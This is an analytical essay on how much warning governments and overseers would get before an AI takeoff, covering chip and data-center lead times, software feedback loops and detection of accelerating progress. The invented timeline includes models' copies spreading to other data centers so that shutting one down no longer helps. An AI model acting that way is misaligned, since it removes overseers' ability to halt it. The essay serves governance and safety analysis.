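# Warning time in compute-bound and software-only AI takeoff

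## What warning time means and what drives AI progress

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems doing AI research make AI progress much faster than before. People have argued since the 1960s about whether one will happen and how fast it would be. For a government, a rival company or a developer's own safety staff, a more practical question is how much warning time they would have, meaning the time between noticing a takeoff and losing the power to do anything about it. Warning time depends largely on whether the acceleration needs more computer chips. Chip factories and data centers take a long time to build, whereas a better algorithm can run immediately on the chips a company already has.

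AI companies have already handed much of their research work to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of approved code written by AI at the AI company Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people giving only broad oversight, and by August that share had reached 26%. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for progress to feed on itself, though newer systems are probably getting close.

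### Compute, software and their product

Compute is computing power, measured either by the chips available or by the calculations they can perform. An AI company needs it for training, which turns a large body of data into a working model by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers. It also needs compute for inference, which means running the finished model, whether to answer customers' questions or to do research. Researchers need compute for experiments too, mostly smaller runs that test an idea before using it in a full training run. These uses compete for the same chips.

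Software progress means gains from better algorithms, data and methods with the chips held fixed. Examples include a training method that reaches the same result with fewer calculations and a fine-tuning technique that makes an already trained model more capable.

Gains from adding chips and gains from improving software multiply. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips buys another 200,000 over a year, tripling its physical compute. In the same year, its researchers find methods that need a third as many calculations for the same result. The company can now do what would have taken 900,000 chips with the old methods, so its effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress) has grown ninefold. Without the new chips, it would have grown threefold.

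Those invented figures are close to real ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year over the past five years, while the leading companies have increased their compute three- to fourfold a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about tenfold a year, which roughly matches the growth in effective compute that Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill cite in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), using an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. The match is loose because the tripling concerns running models, while the Forethought figure concerns training them.

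If growth in chip supply and improvements in software contribute about equally, each adds half an order of magnitude a year, or about a factor of three. If the stock of chips stopped growing and software kept improving at its old rate, effective compute would grow about threefold a year instead of tenfold. Software progress would then have to be twice as fast to keep AI progress at its recent pace, and faster still for a takeoff.

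### Measuring warning time

Warning time runs from the first usable sign of a takeoff to the last moment when action could change its course. A sign is usable only if someone in a position to act can see it and tell it apart from ordinary progress. If only a company's engineers know about a jump in research speed, warning time has begun only for them. This is a current concern because companies use their research systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

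The other end of the interval depends on what people can do. Someone with authority over a data center can halt the work there within hours, while a new law takes months at least. Four months of warning may therefore be plenty of time to halt the work but too little to pass a law.

Warning time is easily confused with hardware lead time, takeoff duration and the takeoff's start date. Hardware lead time runs from the decision to add compute to the day the new chips run. It counts as warning only if the takeoff has to wait for those chips and someone understands what the order means. Takeoff duration is how long the fast period lasts. A forecaster who gives a start date of 2035 gives people years to prepare, which is useful, but does not tell them how long they will have once the takeoff becomes visible.

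An invented timeline pulls these apart:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (January 2030) | AI systems take over most research at one company, and the takeoff begins |
| 6 | The company orders more chips |
| 24 | The new chips start running |
| 28 | Internal figures reach a government and convince it that this is no ordinary progress |
| 30 | Copies of the newest models spread to other data centers, after which closing the company's own no longer helps |
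| 36 | Progress levels off, and the takeoff ends |

The takeoff lasts three years and the hardware lead time is 18 months, yet the government has only two months of warning. If it had understood what the chip order in month 6 meant, it would have had 24 months. But AI companies order chips all the time, and this order looked like the others.

Now suppose the takeoff lasts only eight months and the company must report its research speed every month. The government sees the change in month 1 and can act until month 6, so it has five months of warning even though the takeoff is less than a quarter as long.

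Much of a gradual takeoff may pass while the evidence for it is still faint. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a gradual takeoff as one in which early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones speed it up many times over. The early stages therefore take only slightly less time than people would have expected anyway.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

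Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide the sources of acceleration into three feedback loops. In each loop, AI does work that leads to better AI, which then does more of the work. Each loop has a built-in delay between the work and the resulting improvement.

The software loop has the shortest delay. In this loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, generate training data and find better ways to use a finished model. The main wait is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, though fine-tuning and other enhancements to an existing model can take days. At that pace there can be at most four new generations a year, but there is no fixed limit on how much better each one is.

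In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. The same number of factories then produces better chips. Factories need months to adopt a new technology and many more months to print enough of the new chips to matter. The delay varies a lot. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, whereas ASML has to build an improved machine and the factory has to install it before printing can start.

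The chip production loop increases the number of chips. In this loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. A new chip factory takes years to build, and data centers and power supplies take time too.

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have data on how their staff do it. Chip research relies on physical experiments and specialist knowledge passed from master to apprentice. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. The order matters for warning time because the loop with the shortest delay is also likely to start first. The delays could also shrink if AI finds faster ways to build factories.

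A short delay does not by itself cause a takeoff. When AI takes over a loop, progress jumps once, and it may then slow again as new ideas get harder to find. Whether software progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce improves software enough to more than double the workforce again, and a fully automated loop accelerates. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that a loop would accelerate on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, and they call these numbers very rough. By these estimates, the software loop is the least likely of the three to accelerate, though it would leave the least time to react.

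### Where the contrast came from

The idea of a takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought such a machine was more likely than not to appear in the twentieth century. His argument does not distinguish between designing a better program and designing a better computer, so it gives no indication of how long each step would take.

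A later argument was only about hardware. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it the "speed explosion" and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. It assumes that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work and that human-level AI takes over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is four years.

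But this sum counts only the designers' time. Suppose each new processor also takes a year to manufacture, however fast its designers think. As design time shrinks toward zero, that year remains, so in this simple compute-bound case the explosion levels off at one doubling a year.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg used this contrast to argue about how sudden a takeoff would be. They started from a claim by several AI researchers that computers will match the brain's processing power cheaply within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. The second step is the weak point, since having fast hardware does not mean knowing how to program it. Sandberg explained the reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*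 (2010), the day after presenting the paper. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that AI progress might depend on rare insights that arrive one after another and that extra researchers cannot speed up much.

The course of the explosion depends on whether hardware or software comes last. If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. They then have little computing power to spare for more copies, and the explosion can at first grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving for years after it has become good enough. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the missing insight comes twenty years after hardware became sufficient,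 the original price of one sufficient computer will buy enough power for about a thousand copies when the program first works. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concludes that an early takeoff would be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". He adds that after years of disappointment the breakthrough would catch most societies unready, with little time to make the AI safe. Salamon (2011) made the same point about surplus hardware a few months later.

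The argument has a tension. Sandberg supports the software limit by saying that 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 researching for ten. If so, a thousand extra copies of an AI researcher should not help much either. Copies that think faster would do better, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

The other half has held up less well, because training a leading modern AI model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A company that can only just afford the training can still run many copies of the model. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A large overhang can therefore exist even when companies are buying every chip they can get, contrary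 to the 2010 argument.

### The two pure cases

In a compute-bound takeoff, AI progress is limited by how fast people or machines can make and install new chips. In a software-only takeoff, better software accelerates AI progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The usual objection to the second case is that software research itself depends on compute-heavy experiments, so past some point only more chips would speed it up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance compute would not limit progress in this way until late in the process.

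80,000 Hours describes a similar split over speed. One camp expects the algorithmic loop to produce an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and the other expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Both ranges are estimates of how long the acceleration would last, not of warning time.

Real takeoffs may well be a mix of compute-bound and software-only. Chips that companies had already ordered would keep arriving during a software-driven takeoff, and a burst of software progress could stall while the slower hardware loops continued. A compute-bound takeoff could also become software-driven. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think it plausible that further research would improve those predictions. If AI researchers managed that, a takeoff that had been limited by chip supply would proceed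 without new chips, and a government that had counted on the construction delay would lose it partway through.

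## How long it takes to add computing power

A government that counts on the construction delay needs to know how long it is. The delay depends on how much compute a company wants and how far back along the supply chain someone has to start. A company might rent spare chips within the hour, or it might wait five years for a factory that nobody has started building.

### Factories, machines and wafers

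Companies that do not develop AI carry out the longest stages. A large increase in the supply of AI chips usually starts with TSMC, their main manufacturer, deciding to spend more, and that decision also takes time. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he had spent three or four months asking his customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, whether their demand was real. He was about to commit $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, and a mistake would have been a disaster for TSMC.

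On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, or three to five years in total. In January he had expected TSMC's 2026 spending to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with the real increase in 2028 and 2029. The same lag helps explain the shortage of 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, point out that the AI building boom began in late 2022 but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

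A new manufacturing process takes even longer. Wei puts the time to develop one, build the capacity and ramp it up at five to seven years. That delay matters to a company waiting for a better generation of chips, but not to one that only wants more chips of a current kind.

The factory also needs ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they take 12 to 18 months to deliver. A chipmaker can order them while the building goes up, so they need not add to the total time, but a shortage could still cause delays. In October 2026, TSMC described equipment supply as tight, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on that month's earnings call, though TSMC's finance chief said the company had prepared with its suppliers well in advance.

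When a chip factory is fully running, a wafer (the silicon disc that carries many chips) takes roughly three or four months to go through the machines. This is the shortest wait in the factory, and spending more money can't eliminate it.

In 2026 the main families of AI chips all moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, where they had to compete with phones and PCs for wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of clean room, the dust-free floor space where they stand. Instead, it converted machines from the older 5-nanometer process and moved some production steps to other factories. These measures can raise output within months, but only by a limited amount.

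The new factories will start production later. In April TSMC scheduled volume production at a new 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, for the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona factory for the second half of that year, and at a factory in Japan for 2028. In October it announced another factory in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028. That would be only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, well under Wei's usual figure. Either work on the site was already well advanced or TSMC has become much faster at repeating a design it knows.

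### Memory and packaging

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM uses about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio is heading toward four. Making more AI chips therefore leaves less memory for phones and PCs unless the memory makers add factory capacity.

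Expansion is slow here too. SK Hynix's HBM packaging plant in Indiana is scheduled to open its clean room in the second half of 2028 and begin volume production in the third quarter of 2029, about three years after the company announced those dates (Reuters, *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*, 2026). Companies can bring some projects forward. SK Hynix moved up the timeline for its factory cluster at Yongin in South Korea by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet the demand it expected (Wang, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*, 2026).

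Memory makers and some investors disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung also expects years of shortage, partly because increasingly complex manufacturing limits how fast new capacity can start. But memory makers negotiating long contracts benefit when customers fear a long shortage, and *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that some investors worry record spending will end in oversupply. The contracts are better evidence than either forecast. *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Even if a glut comes in 2028, buyers without contracts would probably struggle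 to get memory in 2027.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory on a shared base, close enough to exchange data at high speed. Supplyics, an anonymous procurement site, puts the lead time for the specialized equipment at 12 to 18 months. This is weak evidence, but it is in line with the wait for lithography machines. Packaging has been in short supply since 2023. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* cites the market research firm TrendForce, which expects the shortage to start easing slightly by 2027 as TSMC expands capacity by over 60% and customers take orders to other companies. Customers can move packaging more easily than wafer production because several companies offer it.

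### Buildings, power and installation

Finished chips need a data center to run in, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one holding hundreds of thousands of chips takes one to two years to build. Build times vary more for sites that draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. The developer Crusoe planned to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction, while Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 gigawatts, had an expected lead time of four to five years. Developers usually put up such sites one building at a time, so the first chips can start running long before the last building is finished.

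Securing electricity for a data center can take longer than constructing the building. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI assumed two to three years because it expected AI companies to push past some of the usual obstacles. A company can connect to the grid instead of building a plant, but only if the utility has power to spare. One cloud company told Wei that it had started work on its power supply five or six years earlier. A company that started in 2026 would not have that head start and could face a similar wait unless it put generators on its own site.

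Installing the chips, cabling them together and testing the whole system takes a few months at most. This is the only stage that has to come after all the others.

### The tightest stage in 2026

Leading-edge wafers were the tightest constraint for most of 2026. In January, cloud companies told Wei that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck and that he should worry about that first. Chiam and colleagues reached the same conclusion in March, when they judged that the packaging shortage was easing and memory would be the next constraint.

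In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. This only partly conflicts with the March analysis. TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match the wafers it expects to produce, so a few extra wafers from a productivity drive can shift the bottleneck from one to the other. Memory will probably remain a constraint for longer than either, if the memory makers are right about 2030.

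Power and data centers had been the main worry in earlier years. TSMC checks on them because it does not want its chips to sit unused in a warehouse, and by October it had sent teams to inspect American sites and their electricity supply. The teams reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. I am somewhat wary of this finding because the companies have a strong motive to look ready, since a customer with nowhere to install its chips risks losing its place in the queue. Wei joked in July that every customer tells him the truth, but that the truths do not add up.

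### Epoch AI's estimates, a year later

Epoch AI put these stages into one table in 2025. Each dollar figure is how much an AI company itself would be investing in compute when that constraint starts to matter, so $300 billion is not the price of a factory. The last column gives evidence from 2026 to compare with each estimate.

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Lead time in years (Epoch AI, 2025) | Evidence from 2026 |
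|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | Chiam and colleagues could find no small clusters free in March |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 | Too short for a large buyer with no reserved supply |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 | TSMC's inspections found no general delay |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 | One cloud company began work on power 5–6 years ahead |
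| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 | TSMC lacks the clean room for more machines |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 | 3–5 by Wei's figures |

The bottom row is still mostly accurate, but the top rows are the most out of date. Renting took no time in 2025 because cloud companies had spare chips. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud provider they knew for a cluster and found that other customers had taken everything. Rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. A buyer willing to pay enough can presumably still get chips quickly, but only by displacing another customer.

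The half-year estimate for purchases has a similar problem. It is still believable for a company that reserved its supply long ago. For one that did not, a lead time of at least two to three years is more relevant, since Wei said in January that TSMC now starts working with customers that far ahead. The estimate for factory upgrades assumes that an existing building has room for more machines, but in 2026 TSMC mostly had to build one first. The evidence on data centers and power is thinner and gives no strong reason to change those rows.

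A company spending far less than $300 billion can also face the longest lead time in the table, the wait for a new factory. The table links that wait to spending of $300 billion, but many companies use the same factories, and in 2026 their combined orders filled them.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb, derived from the table, is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investment grows 10,000-fold from the top row to the bottom row, and the lead time grows by four to five years, so the rule fits. Epoch AI used it to argue that compute growth would slow. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

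Most of the five-year delay comes from investors' caution. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a factor of 67, or a little under two factors of ten, which should add less than two years by itself. But Epoch AI assumes that investors will pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earns, and only then pay for the next, so the longer wait recurs at every step.

A simplified calculation, which treats each 2.2-fold increase as one round of investment, gives about the same dates. If every round takes a year, reaching a trillion dollars takes a little over five years, which leads to about 2030. If lead times instead grow by a year per tenfold increase, each round takes four months longer than the one before, because a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a factor of ten. The first round still takes a year, but the fifth takes two years and four months, and the total comes to a little over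 nine years, which leads to roughly 2035. Epoch AI allows that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, which would give about 2032.

Investors in 2026 were not this cautious. In July, TSMC raised its planned spending for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, before most of the previous plan could have produced any chips, and memory buyers were signing contracts for 2028. When companies order the next round before the last one has arrived, a long lead time delays each chip but does not have to slow the growth rate. Growth may still slow because the factories are full. Epoch AI's general direction therefore looks right, but its date of 2035 depends on the industry being more patient than it has been so far.

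### Colossus and Arizona

The AI company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days and filled it with over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that a project of that size typically takes about two years. Colossus is evidence that construction time may not hold back a takeoff.

xAI was this fast in large part because it skipped the slow stages. It moved into a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, instead of constructing a building, and ran mobile gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The chips came from factories that were already running. TSMC produced one to two million H100s in 2024, so Colossus needed only 5% to 10% of a year's output. The 122 days therefore measure how fast a determined company can convert a building and install chips already made by others.

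TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production. TSMC announced it in May 2020, broke ground in 2021 and aimed to start production in 2024. In 2023 it pushed the start back to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines, but volume production began in the last quarter of 2024 after all. A chip factory has to control dust, vibration and chemicals far more tightly than a data center, and engineers still have to bring down the share of faulty chips after the machines are in.

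The later Arizona factories show which parts of the process get faster with practice. Wei reported in January that the defect rate in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's. The second factory's building was complete by then, and TSMC has since moved the start of volume production up to the third quarter of 2027, which is still at least 18 months after the building was finished. Construction of the third factory has started. In January, TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth factory and the site's first advanced packaging plant.

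Money has not been the obstacle. Focus Taiwan reports an investment of $65 billion in the first three factories and a pledge of another $100 billion. TSMC added $100 billion more in July. When analysts asked when the newest factories would open, Wei had no firm schedule.

### One company, ten times the compute

Suppose a company with 100,000 AI chips decides it wants a million, and every factory is full, so its suppliers have to build new ones. The table below shows how long each stage takes, mostly using the middle of the ranges above. The last two rows are assumptions, including that installation takes as long as the whole Colossus project did.

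| Stage | Length in months | Runs from month | To month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the chip factory | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Wait for lithography machines | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Install the machines and ramp up | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Add memory capacity | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Add packaging lines | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Build the data center | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Build the power supply | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Process and package the chips | 5 | 48 | 53 |
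| Install the chips | 4 | 53 | 57 |

The stages would take 57 months if they overlapped wherever possible, compared with 183 months, or just over 15 years, if they were done one after another. Most of the work can go on at the same time, so the total depends only on the critical path, the longest chain of stages that have to follow one another. Here that chain consists of building the factory, ramping up production, making the chips and installing them. The first chips would arrive before the 57 months are up, since output rises gradually during the ramp-up.

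Speeding up a stage shortens the total wait only if that stage is on the critical path. If the company built its data center and power supply in half the time, it would still wait 57 months. It could even start both as late as month 23 without delaying the expansion. An observer watching for new data centers would then see the first sign of the expansion 34 months before the chips ran, instead of 57.

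If the company can get its chips from existing factories, adding computing power takes 34 months. That covers preparing the data center or its power supply, whichever takes longer, and then installing the chips. If a powered building is ready, it takes nine months, and if the chips have also been made already, it takes four. Colossus was close to the four-month case.

One company could plausibly get its chips this way. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, if there were enough memory and packaging for them. That is most of the 900,000 the company needs. The whole industry could not do the same, because AI already takes nearly 60% of 3-nanometer wafers. Giving it all the rest would raise AI chip output by only about 70% in 2026 and about 16% in 2027. A tenfold increase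 for the whole industry would require new factories.

Leading AI companies have recently increased their compute three- to fourfold a year, a rate that produces a tenfold increase in about two years. This is faster than the 57 or 34 months in the example because the companies and their suppliers placed orders and started construction years earlier. The long lead times apply only to compute beyond what is already ordered or under construction.

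## Takeoff that has to wait for new chips

In a compute-bound takeoff, AI systems may do all the research, and there may be millions of them, but putting more of them to work on the same chips would barely speed things up. Because adding chips can take years, it is tempting to conclude that a takeoff of this kind would give years of warning. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The acceleration needs more compute than exists.
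2. That compute cannot arrive sooner than the hardware lead time.
3. People outside the AI companies can see the expansion while it is under way.
4. Those who see it know what it means and can act.

### Whether today's compute is too little

Some people worried about AI once used a version of this argument to urge developers to advance as quickly as possible, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expected that the smartest AIs would then need nearly all the world's computing hardware, so no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason in 2023. He then rushed to build far more hardware, which works against that reasoning.

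If Anyone Builds It rejects the argument that takeoff has to wait for new chips. If training the smartest AI takes most of the world's chips, those chips can run many copies of it afterwards. Even an AI that needs that many chips just to run might find algorithms that let its successors run on far fewer. A modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there is a lot of room to improve efficiency.

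The electricity comparison shows how far efficiency could rise, but not how quickly an AI could raise it or how many experiments that would take. The point about training is stronger and fits the earlier estimate of millions of AI researchers per developer. But those researchers would need compute for experiments, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that bottleneck mixed.

Forethought's estimates for three feedback loops give rough odds for the first premise. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% once AI also builds the factories. Subtracting gives about a 40% chance of a takeoff that accelerates only with new chips, whether better ones or more of them, and a 10% chance of no acceleration. Taken at face value, these figures make the first premise slightly less likely than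 not, but they leave out regulation and war.

### Chips already on the way

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its committed pipeline (chips and data centers already ordered or under construction) will add another 300,000 within a year. If a takeoff needs 400,000 chips, it can start within a year without anyone placing another order. If it needs a million, the last 600,000 may have to come from factories that nobody has started building, and the factory in the earlier example took 57 months.

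Nobody knows in advance whether takeoff will need 400,000 chips or a million, so the delay could be one year or nearly five. Policy can do little about the chips that are already coming. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if takeoff is fast, the location of the chips is already settled. Policies for building factories and power supplies would matter over the next decade, but not before 2028.

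The lead time could also shrink. Epoch AI suggests that companies could start on permits before they have funding, that robots could speed up construction, and that AI could improve the design of projects. Companies can already start on permits early, but the other two changes need AI that is good at construction, which probably won't exist at the start of a compute-bound takeoff. The first round of building should therefore take about as long as it does now, and later rounds may take less time.

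### Seeing the expansion and understanding it

The safest of the four premises is that the expansion would be visible. Chip factories and power stations are hard to hide, and TSMC tells investors about new factories years before they open. It is much harder for outsiders to see what the chips do once they are running.

AI companies want more chips anyway, which makes it harder to spot a takeoff from their orders. In February 2026, Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, guessed that the gap between the supply of compute and the demand for it was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated, says Google AI Studio lead*. Even 1% a day would multiply the gap almost 38-fold in a year, so his guess is better evidence that the industry feels short of compute than of how fast the gap is growing. With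 customers this eager, ordinary demand is enough to explain an order for a million chips, and the same data center can be used for a takeoff or for chatbots.

They may even be the same project. In the hardware loop that 80,000 Hours describes, more chips run more and better AI workers, who earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. The leading companies' revenue has been growing four- to fivefold a year, slightly faster than their compute. If this loop drives the takeoff, nobody has to decide to start it, and there may be no single chip order that an observer could recognize as the beginning.

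Measurements of AI progress would help, but only to a limited extent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. This result concerns the most extreme case, in which growth heads for infinity at a fixed date. A government could answer an easier question, such as whether progress is three times as fast as last year, and act on the answer without knowing how far the growth will go.

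Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that some solutions, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion occurs. A government that understands a five-year expansion only in its fourth year would probably be too late for these solutions.

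### The gradual scenario

In their work for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call a takeoff of this kind the "gradual scenario". In it, AI-driven improvements in software and chip technology make progress accelerate only if AI and robots also build and run the factories. Construction delays keep progress at about its 2020 to 2024 pace at first, but it then accelerates and eventually becomes extremely fast. The difference between their 75% and 90% estimates implies a chance of about 15% that acceleration depends on the factories in this way.

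They put the eventual doubling time at months or less, which is vague because effective compute already doubles about every three months. As an upper bound, they find it conceivable that effective compute could one day double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as recently. They also estimate that it could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, using only the energy available on Earth. That would take 23 years at the recent pace of tenfold a year, so progress has a lot of room to accelerate before it levels off.

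Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) gives another reason for the slow start. Before new factories open, companies can use a larger share of existing chips for AI training, so training compute may already be growing very fast when AI starts to build factories. That source of growth ends when the share reaches 100%, and factories would have to expand very quickly to match it.

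A takeoff that starts slowly can still finish quickly, because each round of improvement produces AI that is better at making the next one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Installed compute doubles every six months, and by the end research goes ten times as fast on the same compute as it did at the start. The takeoff lasts 18 months, a length Gan takes from an AI Futures Project scenario. The first half of his capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. He assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months.

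Gan's takeoff is not compute-bound. If compute stays frozen at its starting level, his equation still gives a takeoff of about 32 months, with 24 for the first half and eight for the second. The second half is faster mainly because AI gets better at research, and new chips make the finish more abrupt. But the halfway mark depends on how Gan numbers his capability scale, and there is no agreed way to measure equal steps of capability. The pattern of a slow first half and a faster second half is therefore more reliable than the split between 15 months and three.

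The term "slow takeoff" can therefore mislead. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, associates it with growth at a steady but manageable rate. The same passage cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who compares slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took 80 years, slow takeoff would take between ten months and eight years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still very steep.

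Takeoff may finish quickly even with little automation outside software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years, because advances in one research sector help the others and higher output pays for more research.

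### A delay that happens once and a limit on growth

How much the wait for chips helps depends on whether it happens once or recurs. A one-time wait delays the takeoff without changing its speed, while a recurring wait limits the growth rate and so slows every part of the takeoff.

Suppose that automated research could make progress at ten times today's pace. In one case, it first needs a large data center that takes three years to complete, and progress continues at today's pace until then. After that, it needs no more chips, so strictly speaking the takeoff is compute-bound only during the wait. In the other case, the takeoff starts at once, but the supply of new chips limits progress to twice today's pace. The table shows the total progress in each case, measured in years at today's pace.

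| End of year | One delay of three years | Limit of twice today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 23 | 10 |

For three years the delayed takeoff looks like the safer of the two, and then it does ten years' work in one.

Suppose that a government needs to see six months of unusual progress to be convinced, and that action stops helping once total progress reaches ten years' worth. Under the limit, the government is convinced in month 6 and has 54 months to act before month 60. Even if it took two years to recognize a mere doubling of the pace, it would have three years left. With the one-time delay, the pace does not change until month 36, so the government is convinced in month 42 and has a little over two months left. To get 44 months of warning, it would have to understand the significance of the data center order when the company placed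 it.

If the need for new chips causes only a one-time delay, only people who can interpret the construction will have usable warning. Anyone who can measure the progress would have it if chips instead limited growth to a low enough rate. Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring many of the dangers.

Robot manufacturing faces a one-time delay. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, output cannot grow much above current trends until new factories open. Among parts, the tightest limit is the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, which caps humanoid robot production at roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, so production could jump very sharply once the factories open.

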